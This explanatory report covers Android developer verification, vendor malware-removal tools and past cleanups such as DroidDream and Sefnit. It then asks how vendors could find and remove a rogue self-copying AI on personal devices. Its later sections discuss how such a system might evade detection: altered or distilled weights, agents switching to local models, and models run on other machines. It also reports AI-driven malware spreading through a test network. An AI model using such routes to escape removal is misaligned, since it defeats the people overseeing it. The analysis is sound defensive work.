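To register, a developer must provide a legal name, a physical address, an email address and a phone number, and in some cases a government identity document. Full registration outside Google Play costs $25. The developer must also prove control of the app by signing a copy with the app's key. Google does not receive the key, so registration does not let it sign the developer's apps.

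Google gains the ability to block new installations of all of a developer's apps, from any store or website, if it catches the developer distributing malware. Android Authority reports that this applies even if the developer did not write the malware. As with Facebook's certificate, the block also affects harmless apps, but people who already have them can keep using them. Play Protect handles the removal of harmful apps already on phones.

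### The timetable

Google is introducing the rule in stages.

| Date | Countries | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | All | Google opens registration to all developers |
| August 2026 | All | Google launches limited accounts for hobbyists and a route for installing unregistered apps |
| September 30, 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand | The check begins with apps from seven stores |
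| From January 2027 | All, gradually | The check begins elsewhere, starting with the same seven stores |
| Over the following months | All | The check extends to every source of apps |

The seven stores are Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. Google's instructions to developers and distributors suggest that the rule will be fully in operation by March 1, 2027, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*. The rule covers certified devices with Android 8 or later, as Google's *Learn about Android developer verification* states. That excludes most phones in China and Russia, according to elbalad.news' *جوجل تقلب عالم أندرويد رأسا على عقب*.

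Google may already be applying the rule to apps from more sources in the first four countries than its timetable suggests, though the evidence is thin. Google announced that it would start with apps from the seven stores, but Siddiqui relays one Reddit user's account of trouble with apps from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and F-Droid, a store for open-source apps.

### Installing an app from an unverified developer

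Google originally announced the rule without a general exception for users. Open-source developers objected that it would effectively end sideloading, the installation of apps from outside a store. In November 2025 Google promised a way through for experienced users, as Jacobs, in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*, reports. This is the "advanced flow", and Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, sets out the steps:

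1. The owner opens the phone's developer options and turns on the setting for apps from unverified developers.
2. They unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them.
3. They restart the phone.
4. They wait 24 hours.
5. They return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The owner has to do this only once if they choose the indefinite option. The phone still warns them about each unregistered app, but they can tap "Install anyway".

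Google designed these steps to counter a kind of fraud in which a scammer phones someone, says their savings are in danger, and talks them through installing a harmful app. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote session that lets the scammer watch. Google says the one-day wait gives the victim time to calm down or ask somebody for advice.

Experienced Android users can avoid the restart and the wait by installing apps with the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that usually runs on a connected computer. An app called Shizuku provides similar access on the phone itself. Employers can install unregistered apps on phones they manage. Versions of Android maintained by independent groups, such as GrapheneOS, do not include the check.

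Students and hobbyists can also distribute an app to at most 50 devices without paying or showing identification. Google raised this limit from 20. Each recipient has to send the developer an identifier from their phone, which the developer enters in Google's system to authorize that device.

### The case for verification and the objections

Google's main argument is that anonymity makes malware easy to replace. When Google takes down a harmful app, its author can return with a new one under a new name. Google's *Frequently asked questions* contends that identity checks make this harder by tying each app to a real person or organization. A blocked attacker then needs a new identity as well as a new app.

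Google also says its own analysis found malware to be more than 90 times as common in sideloaded apps as in apps from Google Play, according to Android Authority's *Android's new developer verification rollout begins, sideloading changes are next*. This suggests that the problem is concentrated where Google has had the least control, although Google has an interest in its own store. To show the scale of fraud, Google cites a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. It is unclear from these figures how much of the fraud involved an Android app, so they are of little use in estimating how much verification would prevent.

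Hackaday's *Google Unveils New Process For Installing Unverified Android Apps* (2026) predicts that scammers will buy accounts from developers who have already passed the check. Malware authors do try this, and in response Google holds developers responsible for everything that appears under their accounts. The threat of losing all their apps may deter developers with a business to protect, but it will probably do less to deter those who have abandoned their apps.

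The rule creates a particular problem for F-Droid, which usually builds apps from their source code and signs them with its own keys. Two versions of an app can therefore have the same name but different signatures. Google will normally assign the name to whoever has the most known installs. For many apps this would be F-Droid, and the original developer would have to choose another name to distribute the app elsewhere.

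Users can opt out of the rule through the advanced flow, and there are exceptions for developers' tools and independent versions of Android. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, is therefore wrong to claim that it will apply to every device with "no opt-out". The campaign's broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because developers who never wanted to deal with Google must now register with it or ask their users to go through a day-long procedure, which many will probably abandon.

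Some developers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example if they write apps for dissidents. Google accepts this and says it will not publish developers' details, but it has not promised to withhold them from governments. Developers in countries under sanctions may have trouble proving their identity. People could still install their apps through the advanced flow, but only if they accept a warning that the developer is unverified.

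## Finding and removing software that is already installed

When a vendor withdraws a program's permission to run, the program's files usually stay on the device, and so do the changes it has already made. Malware may have altered the browser's settings, for example, or installed a second program that the vendor has not blocked. Cleaning this up, which security engineers call remediation, requires software on the device that can find the unwanted program, delete it and undo its changes. Apple, Google and Microsoft all supply scanners that do this, and have used them on a large scale. But when Microsoft cleaned up after Sefnit, malware that had infected about four million PCs in 2013, roughly half of those PCs were still at risk two months later.

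### From a sample to a removal

The work starts with a copy of the harmful program, called a sample. Vendors get some of their samples from customers. When XProtect catches malware on a Mac, Apple may ask the owner to share the file. Google asks Android owners to upload unfamiliar apps so that it can examine the code.

Analysts study the sample to learn what it installs, how it starts itself, and how it differs from ordinary software. They then write a rule for recognizing it. Apple uses a rule format called YARA. Each rule lists pieces of text or code and specifies which of them a file must contain to match. For example, a rule might match any program smaller than two megabytes that contains a certain web address and at least two of three odd error messages. Such a rule would still catch a program after many of the small changes that defeat a revocation ticket.

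The vendor then sends the rule to devices, where the scanner compares it with the files it finds. Deleting a matching file is often not enough, because the program may already be running in memory and may have added an instruction to start again when the computer restarts. A thorough cleanup stops the program, deletes its files and removes the startup instruction. If the scanner misses one component, that component may download the others again.

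Microsoft's removal tool also sends the company basic information when it detects malware or encounters an error, and Microsoft uses these reports to track how common each kind of malware is. The reports cover only PCs on which the tool has run, so they omit infections on other PCs.

Rules like these work only for software that someone has already captured and studied, and rules for finding AI models would have the same limit.

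### XProtect and XProtect Remediator

XProtect checks a Mac program when it first opens, when its files change, and when Apple sends new rules. It also looks for suspicious behavior, which helps Apple discover malware it has no rule for yet.

A separate component, XProtect Remediator, searches for malware that has already run. Apple introduced it in 2022 to replace the Malware Removal Tool. It runs 24 scanners in the background every day, and most of them seem to target a single family of malware. The owner gets no notification when it removes something, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What happened to XProtect this week?* (2025), a post on a blog that follows Apple's security updates closely. The Mac does log the removal, and other security software can detect the removal.

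Apple has published little about how Remediator works. In *XUnprotect*, Nakagawa (2025) reverse-engineered a September 2024 version and worked out the logic of 15 of its scanners. He found that besides matching files against rules, they trace where a suspicious file came from using a label that macOS attaches to files. Remediator can also read text in images to detect tricks that persuade people to ignore Gatekeeper's warnings. Some of the scanners detect malware without removing it.

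Remediator doesn't always run its daily scan. It runs full scans on a laptop only when the laptop is plugged in, and normally when it is awake and not busy, so several days can pass without one. Scans that start may not finish, because Remediator now stops any that exceed a time limit. A full set used to take an hour or more. The time limit most often affects the scanner for Adload, a common advertising program, which has more than 1,000 rules to check. Owners get no warning about missed scans, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Inside XProtect Remediator, and how it could save us from disaster* points out.

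To delete malware from anywhere on a Mac, Remediator needs access to almost everything on it, including the owner's private documents. Some of its scanners also run with root privileges. Mistakes in Remediator are therefore dangerous. Another researcher, Gergely Kalman, found a flaw that could expose the contents of files through Remediator's access, and Nakagawa found more vulnerabilities that he considered basic.

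### Google Play Protect

Play Protect scans apps from every source on an Android phone, once a day and whenever the owner asks. According to Google's *On-device protections*, the phone contacts Google during the daily scan only if it finds a suspicious app, which saves data. A phone without a connection can still block some well-known harmful apps, and it runs a full scan when it reconnects.

Play Protect's response depends on how harmful Google considers the app. It deletes the most harmful apps automatically and can block later attempts to install them. It disables less harmful ones but leaves them on the phone with their data, and the owner can delete them or turn them back on. In other cases it only suggests that the owner uninstall the app. Google says owners get a notification after an automatic deletion "in most cases", so some deletions may happen without one.

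Android Authority's *Android security gets aggressive as Google bans thousands of developers* (2026) reports Google's latest yearly figures, which are for 2025. Google says it kept more than 1.75 million apps out of its store because they broke its policies. Many of these probably weren't malware, since an app can break the rules by asking for too much personal data. Google also says Play Protect found 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store. This figure counts apps rather than infected phones, and attackers can easily produce many slightly different copies of one program.

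Google says Play Protect checks more than 350 billion apps every day, up from 200 billion in an older description. That figure must count the same popular apps many times, because there are far fewer different apps than that. Google also says that one of Play Protect's fraud protections covers 2.8 billion devices, and 350 billion checks would come to 125 apps on each of them.

In 2025, the same fraud protection blocked 266 million attempts to install apps. It blocks apps that come from sources such as browsers and messaging apps and request certain sensitive permissions, so some of the blocked apps may have been harmless. All these numbers come from Google, and they don't measure how many harmful apps it deleted from people's phones or how many it missed.

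### Defender and the Malicious Software Removal Tool

Microsoft Defender is the general antivirus program that comes with Windows. It checks files as people download or open them, and runs scheduled scans. It usually moves malware to quarantine, a storage area where files cannot run. An administrator can restore a file if Defender quarantined it by mistake.

The Malicious Software Removal Tool checks for a shorter list of threats that Microsoft considers widespread. Microsoft generally releases a new version on the second Tuesday of each month. The June 2026 version added 13 entries. Because the tool comes through Windows Update, it can also reach PCs whose owners use another company's antivirus or none.

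The tool runs silently unless it finds malware, in which case it notifies the next administrator who logs in. It may also suggest a full scan, which can take several hours. If malware has infected ordinary files, the tool prompts the user before cleaning them. Microsoft warns that cleaning can destroy some data and that the tool may not be able to restore some files to their original state. Some removals also require a restart or manual steps.

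The scanners compare as follows.

| Scanner | When it scans | What it removes without asking | What the owner can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| XProtect | When a program first opens or changes, and when new rules arrive | Known malware, which it moves to the Trash | The file, though XProtect would presumably block it again |
| XProtect Remediator | Daily, if the Mac is awake and lightly used; laptops must be plugged in | Malware that its scanners recognize, without notifying the owner | Probably nothing, except from a backup |
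| Google Play Protect | Daily, at installation and on request | The most harmful apps; it disables others | Disabled apps and their data |
| Microsoft Defender | As people use files, and on a schedule | Most malware it recognizes, which it quarantines | Quarantined files, with administrator rights |
| Malicious Software Removal Tool | About once a month | Listed malware; it asks before cleaning infected files | Probably nothing, except from a backup |

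### Zoom's hidden web server

Vendors can also use these scanners on software from legitimate companies. In July 2019 the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh disclosed a flaw in the videoconferencing program Zoom that could let an attacker use a Mac's camera without the owner's permission. The flaw involved a small web server, a program that waits for requests and responds to them. Zoom had installed it in a hidden folder on people's Macs to save them a click, and most users did not know it was there.

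Uninstalling Zoom removed the app but left the server running. The server could then reinstall Zoom without the owner's knowledge, as The Next Web's *Apple steps in to automatically remove Zoom’s risky software from Macs* (2019) reported. People who had tried Zoom once and deleted it were still exposed, and many had probably forgotten they ever had it.

Zoom released an update that removed the server on July 9, 2019. Sophos' *Apple quietly removes Zoom's hidden web server from Macs* (2019) explains that this did not protect people who had not installed the update or had already deleted the app. Zoom could no longer reach the second group, but Apple could. On July 10, Apple released version 1.45 of MRT, the predecessor of Remediator, with instructions to delete the server. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has pushed an update to MRT* (2019) called this the first known use of the tool against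 a vulnerable product instead of malware.

Apple announced the removal through the news site TechCrunch and didn't explain to owners how it worked, so they did not know whether they had to restart their Macs. An Apple document from 2018 indicated that they did, but some users had seen MRT run straight after an update. Others reported that the server was still there after they installed the new version, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2019). Apple's current documentation describes a system that removes malware as soon as it receives new information.

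The same blog later wrote that Macs came closer to disaster in July 2019 than at any time before or since, and credited MRT with preventing it. The danger was real, because researchers also found a flaw in the server that left Macs open to remote attacks. It is hard to know how complete the cleanup was, but reports of servers left behind suggest that some Macs remained exposed for a while.

### DroidDream

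Google had used a similar power on phones eight years earlier. On March 1, 2011, it learned that Android Market, the forerunner of Google Play, was offering apps that contained malware called DroidDream. The apps exploited flaws in older versions of Android to take control of the phone. Cannings (2011), then Android's head of security, wrote in *An Update on Android Market Security* that Google removed the apps from the store within minutes of finding out. By then they had been available for about four days.

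Estimates of the outbreak's size vary. Early reports, such as Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011), gave figures of 21 apps and 50,000 downloads, but the number of known apps soon rose above 50. The security company Symantec estimated that between 50,000 and 200,000 people had downloaded at least one of them.

On March 5, Google announced that it was deleting the apps from phones remotely. It also installed a program called Android Market Security Tool March 2011 on the affected phones to undo changes the malware had made, which would have remained after the apps were deleted. Owners did not have to do anything. Google emailed them about the installation and sent a second email within 24 hours of the repair.

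Google seems to have chosen the phones at least partly from its download records. One reader commented under Cannings' post that he had received the email even though he had already deleted the apps himself and updated his phone to a version of Android that DroidDream could not attack. Google can use such records to find affected devices quickly, but they don't help with software that people obtained elsewhere. Play Protect now covers those apps too by scanning the phone.

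Google could not be certain that it had removed everything. A program that has taken full control of a phone can hide other components, and a researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch* advised owners to factory-reset affected phones. Google's tool also did not repair the flaws that DroidDream had exploited. Android 2.2.2 and later versions were safe, but owners of phones running earlier versions had to wait for a fix from manufacturers and carriers, and some never expected to get one.

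### The Sefnit botnet

Microsoft's action against Sefnit in 2013 was much larger. Sefnit was malware that turned PCs into a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The criminals used it to mine bitcoin and to click on advertisements for a share of the advertisers' money. The malware dated from 2009, and Microsoft's removal tool had included a rule for it since January 2012.

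In 2013 a new version of Sefnit appeared that communicated through Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom by passing messages through several computers. Tor's developers noticed the botnet because it overwhelmed their normal traffic. The number of people connecting directly to Tor each day rose from about 500,000 in mid-August to more than 3 million within a few weeks, according to Microsoft's *Mevade and Sefnit*. Microsoft later estimated that four million PCs were running Sefnit at the peak.

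Microsoft updated its security software to remove the new version, but this left behind a copy of Tor that Sefnit had installed as a Windows service, a program that Windows starts automatically in the background. The service continued to connect to the Tor network after Sefnit was gone. This copy of Tor was an old version, 0.2.3.25, and did not update itself. Geoff McDonald, an antivirus researcher at Microsoft, acknowledged that it had no serious known flaws at the time. He worried that someone would probably find one later and could then infect millions of PCs at once, as Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal* reported.

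Many people use Tor for legitimate reasons, so Microsoft needed to distinguish their copies from Sefnit's. It asked the Tor Project, which develops the software, whether an ordinary user would install Tor in the same folders as Sefnit did and as a service. Andrew Lewman, the project's executive director, recalled answering that this was "very, very unlikely". Microsoft could therefore recognize Sefnit's copies by their unusual location and configuration.

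Microsoft removed the services in two stages, according to a passage from its account that a reader copied to Slashdot. On October 27, 2013, it changed the rules in all its security programs, including Defender on Windows 8 and Security Essentials, a free antivirus program that owners had to install themselves. On November 12, it added the same cleanup to the Malicious Software Removal Tool and sent the tool out through Windows Update. Both steps also applied to PCs where Microsoft had already removed the rest of Sefnit.

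### How many PCs Microsoft cleaned

Most accounts say that Microsoft cleaned about two million PCs. The figure comes from Microsoft's own estimates. Threatpost reported these as four million Sefnit clients in August and two million PCs still at risk by the end of December. Help Net Security credited Microsoft with cleaning the other two million in two months.

Microsoft was probably responsible for most of the decline, but the difference between two estimates would also include PCs whose owners used another company's antivirus, reinstalled Windows or replaced the machine. The timing is also uncertain. O'Neill, in *Microsoft's secret battle against the Tor botnet*, wrote that Tor had already lost two million users by October because of the removal of Sefnit. If so, much of the decline came before Microsoft began to remove the Tor services on October 27.

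The two million PCs still at risk were probably not running Microsoft's security software. Windows Update should have delivered the removal tool to some of them, so many presumably weren't receiving updates either. Microsoft published instructions for removing the service by hand, but owners had to know they had a problem.

Halving the number of exposed PCs was a considerable success against malware whose main danger lay in the future, but the same reduction would fall far short of stopping an AI system that copies itself. Finding such a system might also be harder, because Microsoft knew exactly which version of Tor to look for and where Sefnit had put it.

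### Whether Microsoft deleted Tor

In January 2014 several news sites reported that Microsoft had secretly deleted Tor from people's computers. At least some of these reports were based on O'Neill's article for the Daily Dot. A Microsoft spokesman then told the Daily Dot that the company had removed services started by Sefnit but "does not uninstall Tor, remove any Tor binaries, or prevent users from using Tor". According to the spokesman, then, Microsoft stopped Windows from starting Sefnit's copy of Tor but left the binaries, or program files, on the disk.

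The Daily Dot corrected its article, and CoinDesk corrected *Microsoft Destroys Bitcoin Mining Botnet Sefnit* (2014). Windows Report stated in *Microsoft did not remotely uninstall Tor software from computers to halt botnet* that the original source had been wrong. Paganini's *Sefnit botnet* (2014) still claims that Microsoft removed the Tor Browser, without informing Tor's developers, from more than two million PCs, including those of people who had installed it on purpose.

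Microsoft's version is more convincing. Its original account already described removing the "Sefnit-added Tor client service", before the controversy gave it a reason to choose its words carefully. Lewman's recollection also shows that Microsoft had tried to avoid affecting ordinary Tor users and had contacted the project. However, Microsoft seems to overstate this contact when it says it consulted the developers to help plan the cleanup. According to O'Neill, the two sides exchanged only one question and answer, and the developers did not know what Microsoft was doing.

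Microsoft could have deleted Tor, as critics said. It could have used the same rule to make its scanners remove the program files, or look for Tor in the folders where people normally install it. Lewman was not very worried, because he assumed that Microsoft had used Security Essentials, which people chose to install. He overlooked the removal tool, which arrived with Windows updates. Its users had to accept a license once, but few would have expected that license to cover a decision about Tor.

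### Sefnit's distributors and its return

Removing Sefnit did not stop its operators from infecting more PCs. Microsoft traced many of the infections to Rotbrow, a browser add-on that users saw as "Browser Protector" or "Browser Defender". According to Microsoft's *Rotbrow*, the add-on had existed since at least 2011, but the company first saw it do anything malicious only in the months before December 2013, when it added Rotbrow to the removal tool. The add-on had therefore been on people's PCs for about two years before Microsoft had a clear reason to delete it.

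The tool found far more to remove after Microsoft expanded the list of programs it looks for. It cleaned 17.8 of every 1,000 PCs it scanned in the last quarter of 2013, up from 5.6 in the previous quarter. Lemos (2014), in *Microsoft Security Report Shows Most Malware Infects by Deception*, attributes the increase to two popular but deceptive programs that Microsoft added to the list. Many of these PCs had presumably carried the programs for some time, so the earlier, lower figure partly reflected what Microsoft had chosen to look for.

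Europol (2014) cites researchers at Facebook who found that in April 2014 Sefnit's operators switched the botnet from Tor to SSH, an encrypted connection that administrators often use to control computers remotely. A rule that looked for Sefnit's Tor service would have missed a PC infected only with the new version.

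## Recognizing an AI model on a personal computer

Sefnit's copy of Tor stood out because of where it was installed. A rogue AI would be harder to identify because it would probably use the same open-weight models and free programs that many people use lawfully. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in 2026 that malware driven by an open-weight model can spread through a test network.

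### What a running model leaves behind

To run a model, a computer needs the weights and a program that does the arithmetic with them, usually called a runner. The weights are easy to notice because the files are large. Many local runners build on llama.cpp, a free program that reads weights in a format called GGUF. A GGUF file has a recognizable header that gives the model's design, its size and the precision of its numbers. A scanner could therefore identify the file by its contents, much as XProtect identifies malware.

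*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested what traces llama.cpp and two other popular programs for running AI models, Ollama and LM Studio, leave on Windows and Linux computers. Murtuza ran ten prompts through each, shut the computer down and searched the disk. LM Studio had saved the whole conversation. Ollama had saved the prompts typed into its own command line but not the model's replies, and it kept no such history of requests from other programs. Prompts entered in llama.cpp's interactive mode left no trace on the disk. *LangurTrace* (2025) describes a free tool for investigators that collects such traces automatically.

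While a model is running, its weights, instructions and output are also in the computer's memory, but they disappear from memory when the program closes. This has often happened by the time an investigator examines a seized computer. A vendor's scanner could check the memory while the program is still running.

Heavy use of memory and the graphics chip is a weaker sign that a computer is running an AI model. A model takes up several gigabytes of memory while loaded and keeps the chip busy while it generates a response, but games and video editing software do the same. Apple and Microsoft also supply their own small models with some devices.

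Network traffic may not reveal a local model, because the model needs no connection once its weights are on the disk. Downloading 35 GB of weights takes about 47 minutes at 100 megabits per second and looks much like downloading a game. Malware that carried its own model would have to move files this large between computers, and Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Goldman, expects security teams to be able to notice that. He warns that this will get harder as models get smaller.

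Some companies already search their computers for local models. The security software company Splunk has a detection rule, *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*, that raises an alert when a PC starts one of eight named runners or uses certain AI programming libraries. Splunk calls unapproved use "shadow AI". The rule suits employers, who can forbid these programs. On home PCs, it would mostly flag people who had installed a runner on purpose, often to keep their documents private or work offline. About 179,000 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, the runner Ollama, according to StorageReview.

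### Why an exact match is weak evidence

A scanner could compare the fingerprint of a weights file with those of published models. A match would almost certainly mean the file is an exact copy, but any change to the file would prevent a match, as with Apple's revocation tickets.

People often change models for ordinary reasons. They fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, merge several models into one, or quantize a model by storing its numbers less precisely to save space. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models there have no documentation of which model they came from.

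Measuring the similarity between two models' weights works better than looking for an exact match. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples numbers from the same positions in both models. It gave a quantized copy of Mistral 7B a similarity of 0.998 to the original, where 1 is the maximum, and gave an unrelated model of the same shape 0.003. Sampling a model of this size takes about two minutes over an ordinary connection. The tool's reference data for 37 base models fits in 57 MB, so a vendor could plausibly send a similar tool to PCs in a routine update.

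These comparisons still fail for some altered models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one common method of comparing weights directly could not handle a widely used form of quantization at all, although another method recognized every fine-tuned model in the test. Distillation is even harder to detect, because a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. The two models share no weights, so comparing weights cannot show that they are related.

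Even a perfect match would identify only the model, not what it is doing. One PC may use it to summarize letters while another runs a rogue agent on the same weights. A vendor could tell them apart by reading the model's instructions and the record of its actions, but Murtuza warns that such records can reveal more than a private diary. To make fewer mistakes, a vendor might therefore have to read more of its customers' private material.

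### Which devices could hold a capable model

A model's weights must fit in memory for it to run at a useful speed. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by the eight bits in a byte. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 GB, and one with 1.05 trillion needs 525 GB. The program running the model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text the model is processing.

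| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Consumer hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | A recent phone, or a laptop with 8 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A desktop with 64 GB or more |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 525 GB | A 512 GB desktop at the very most |

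Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because runners keep some of the numbers at higher precision. The 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B uses 4.4 GB for 7.2 billion parameters, or about 4.9 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 43 GB and the trillion-parameter model about 640 GB.

Most phones sold in 2026 have 8 to 16 GB of memory, which they share with the operating system and other apps, so they can run only small models. Most ordinary laptops can run somewhat larger ones. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of its own memory, slightly less than the 70-billion-parameter model needs. A runner can put the weights that don't fit in the PC's main memory, but the model then runs more slowly.

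Apple's Mac Studio has much more room because its processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. The M5 Max version goes up to 128 GB, according to Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. The M5 Ultra version goes up to 512 GB, but a shortage of memory chips has raised the price to at least $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Manufacturers count memory in gigabytes slightly larger than a billion bytes, so this machine holds about 550 billion bytes. The model's 525 GB of weights would leave at most 25 GB for everything else. An owner would probably have to store the model at fewer than 4 bits per weight, which makes its answers worse, or split it between several machines.

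Few home PCs come close to this. In a November 2026 survey of users of the game store Steam, 35% had graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and only 2.3% had 24 GB, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). These figures are rough. The survey had put the share with 24 GB at 5.4% a month earlier, and actual ownership would not have fallen that fast. HotHardware suspects that Steam sometimes counts a PC's main memory as graphics memory. Steam's users are also gamers, whose PCs are probably more powerful than average.

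Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2025 that the best models able to run on one RTX 5090 graphics card matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on standard tests. Epoch AI has also said that billions of people can access open models that run on a personal computer. That can be true only of much smaller models, since few people own such a powerful card.

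Gaming cards are good value as AI hardware. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, a high-end gaming chip cost less than a tenth as much as a data-center chip and offered three to six times as much theoretical computing power per dollar. The paper estimated that data-center chips would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025. Running a finished model that fits on one card avoids most of the difficulty of making many chips work together. The prices predate the memory shortage, so the comparison may have changed.

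The number of capable devices will probably grow even if people keep their current hardware, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. A vendor that searched only high-memory machines would therefore need to lower its memory cutoff regularly. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open model of 2026, though this is only one speaker's forecast.

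### Models that run on someone else's computer

An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions such as opening files or running commands. Many agents send each request to a model on a company's servers and carry out the reply on the owner's PC. The PC then needs no large weights file and little extra memory, so the signs described above would mostly be missing.

The company that runs the model can stop such an agent by closing its account, wherever the PC is and whoever made its operating system. The agent needs a new reply from the model for every step, so its access works like a permission that expires very quickly. The company can also monitor how customers use its servers, but this monitoring doesn't cover a model that runs on a home PC.

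A scanner that recognizes the agent program may still not locate the model. In January 2026 Ollama added support for the interface that Anthropic's models use, and StorageReview notes that people now run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with local models. Anthropic could cut off an agent that depended on its servers, but not one that could use a local model. A runner can also answer requests from other computers, so an agent might act on one person's laptop while its model runs on another person's desktop. Removing the agent would leave the model running.

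### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a rogue AI is running on 100,000 of a billion devices, and a scanner finds 99% of the affected devices but wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It would correctly flag 99,000 devices and wrongly flag 99,990 of the other 999,900,000, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false.

The proportion depends heavily on how many devices are affected and how many the vendor searches. For example, the vendor could leave out devices with too little memory to hold the model. If that left 50 million devices, including all the affected ones, the same scanner would do much better.

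| Devices searched | Affected devices | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99,990 | 50% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 990 | About 100,000 | 1% |
| 50 million | 100,000 | 99,000 | 4,990 | 95% |

Nearly all alarms would be false early in an outbreak, when removing a few copies would do the most good. Searching only powerful machines would also help less than the table suggests, because people who lawfully run local models tend to own such machines.

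Even an error rate of 0.01% is optimistic. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives in 107 comparisons between models from different families, but a tool that was wrong almost 3% of the time could produce the same result by luck. Supporting a rate as low as 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 comparisons without a mistake. They acknowledge that their result means only "no errors at this scale".

Lawful users are a bigger problem than random errors. If one device in a hundred had a legitimate copy of the model the rogue AI used, even a scanner that identified the model perfectly would flag about 10 million innocent owners.

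Automatic deletion would therefore be hard to justify based on one scan. Many owners could download the model again, but someone who had fine-tuned it might lose the only copy of their work. A second check would remove most of the false alarms in the first example. If it confirmed 99% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, 98,010 affected devices and about 1,000 others would remain on the list.

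These figures hold only if the second check relies on different evidence, because comparing the weights again would flag the same lawful users. The vendor could instead check whether the program had installed itself without the owner's involvement, or ask the owner. A program with administrator rights might answer for the owner, so the vendor would want a confirmation that software cannot fake, such as holding down the power button on a Mac.

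The vendor could also suspend the program immediately and delete it only after the second check, much as Play Protect disables some apps without removing them. If the scanner had flagged the program wrongly, the owner would lose the use of it for a while but keep the files.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to treat a false accusation as worse than a missed detection, but in a search for an AI system that copies itself, missing a device could be the worse error. The scanner in the first example misses 1,000 affected devices, and the second check wrongly clears another 990.

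## Which devices an order reaches, and how fast

Apple, Google and Microsoft count their devices in billions, but an order from the vendor, such as an update, a blocklist entry or a removal rule, would reach some of these devices late and others not at all. For example, the Conficker botnet was still on nearly a million PCs six years after Microsoft had repaired the flaw it used. Many more devices fall outside the vendors' counts. Criminals built the BADBOX 2.0 botnet out of Android devices that Google does not control.

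### What the vendors count

Apple (2026) announced in January 2026 that it had more than 2.5 billion active devices. In July it reported a new high but gave no number. *Apple Now Has Over 1 Billion Active iPhones Worldwide* (2021) put the 2021 total at 1.65 billion, which included iPads, iPods, Apple TVs and Apple Watches as well as phones and computers. Just over 1 billion of those devices were iPhones. If the proportion has stayed the same, roughly 1.5 billion iPhones are now in use.

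Microsoft (2026) reported more than 1.6 billion monthly active Windows devices in April 2026. This count presumably includes PCs that people turned on only once that month, so the number Microsoft could reach in a given week must be lower.

Google's *The Android Show* (2025) reported more than 3 billion active Android devices in over 190 countries. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reported that Google was still using the same round number a year later, but for Android's users. Google has based its device count on Play Store data, which leaves out versions of Android without the store, such as Amazon's, as The Verge's *There are now 2.5 billion active Android devices* (2019) pointed out. The device count is therefore closer to the number of devices Google can reach than to the number that run Android.

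### Devices outside the channel

Windows 10 PCs are probably the largest group that Microsoft has stopped fully protecting. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and *Windows 11 breaks the billion-user mark, faster than Windows 10* (Pippig, 2026) gives October 2026 as the end of the extension offered at the time. Ed Tittel's *Windows 11 Hits One Billion Active Users* cites the web analytics firm StatCounter, which put Windows 10 at 41.75% of users and Windows 11 at 55.18% around November 2025. Tittel combined these shares with Microsoft's claim of a billion Windows 11 users to estimate that about 757 million people used Windows 10. Applying StatCounter's Windows 10 share to Microsoft's later count of 1.6 billion devices gives 668 million.

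Both results are rough. StatCounter estimates shares from website visits, while Microsoft tracks devices directly, and the two can disagree. TechRadar noted that StatCounter had shown Windows 11 losing share for two months just before Microsoft announced its billionth user. Many owners will also have upgraded or replaced their PCs since November 2025, but others cannot upgrade because Windows 11 has stricter hardware requirements. Chipp.in cites estimates that this affects several hundred million devices, though Microsoft has never published a number.

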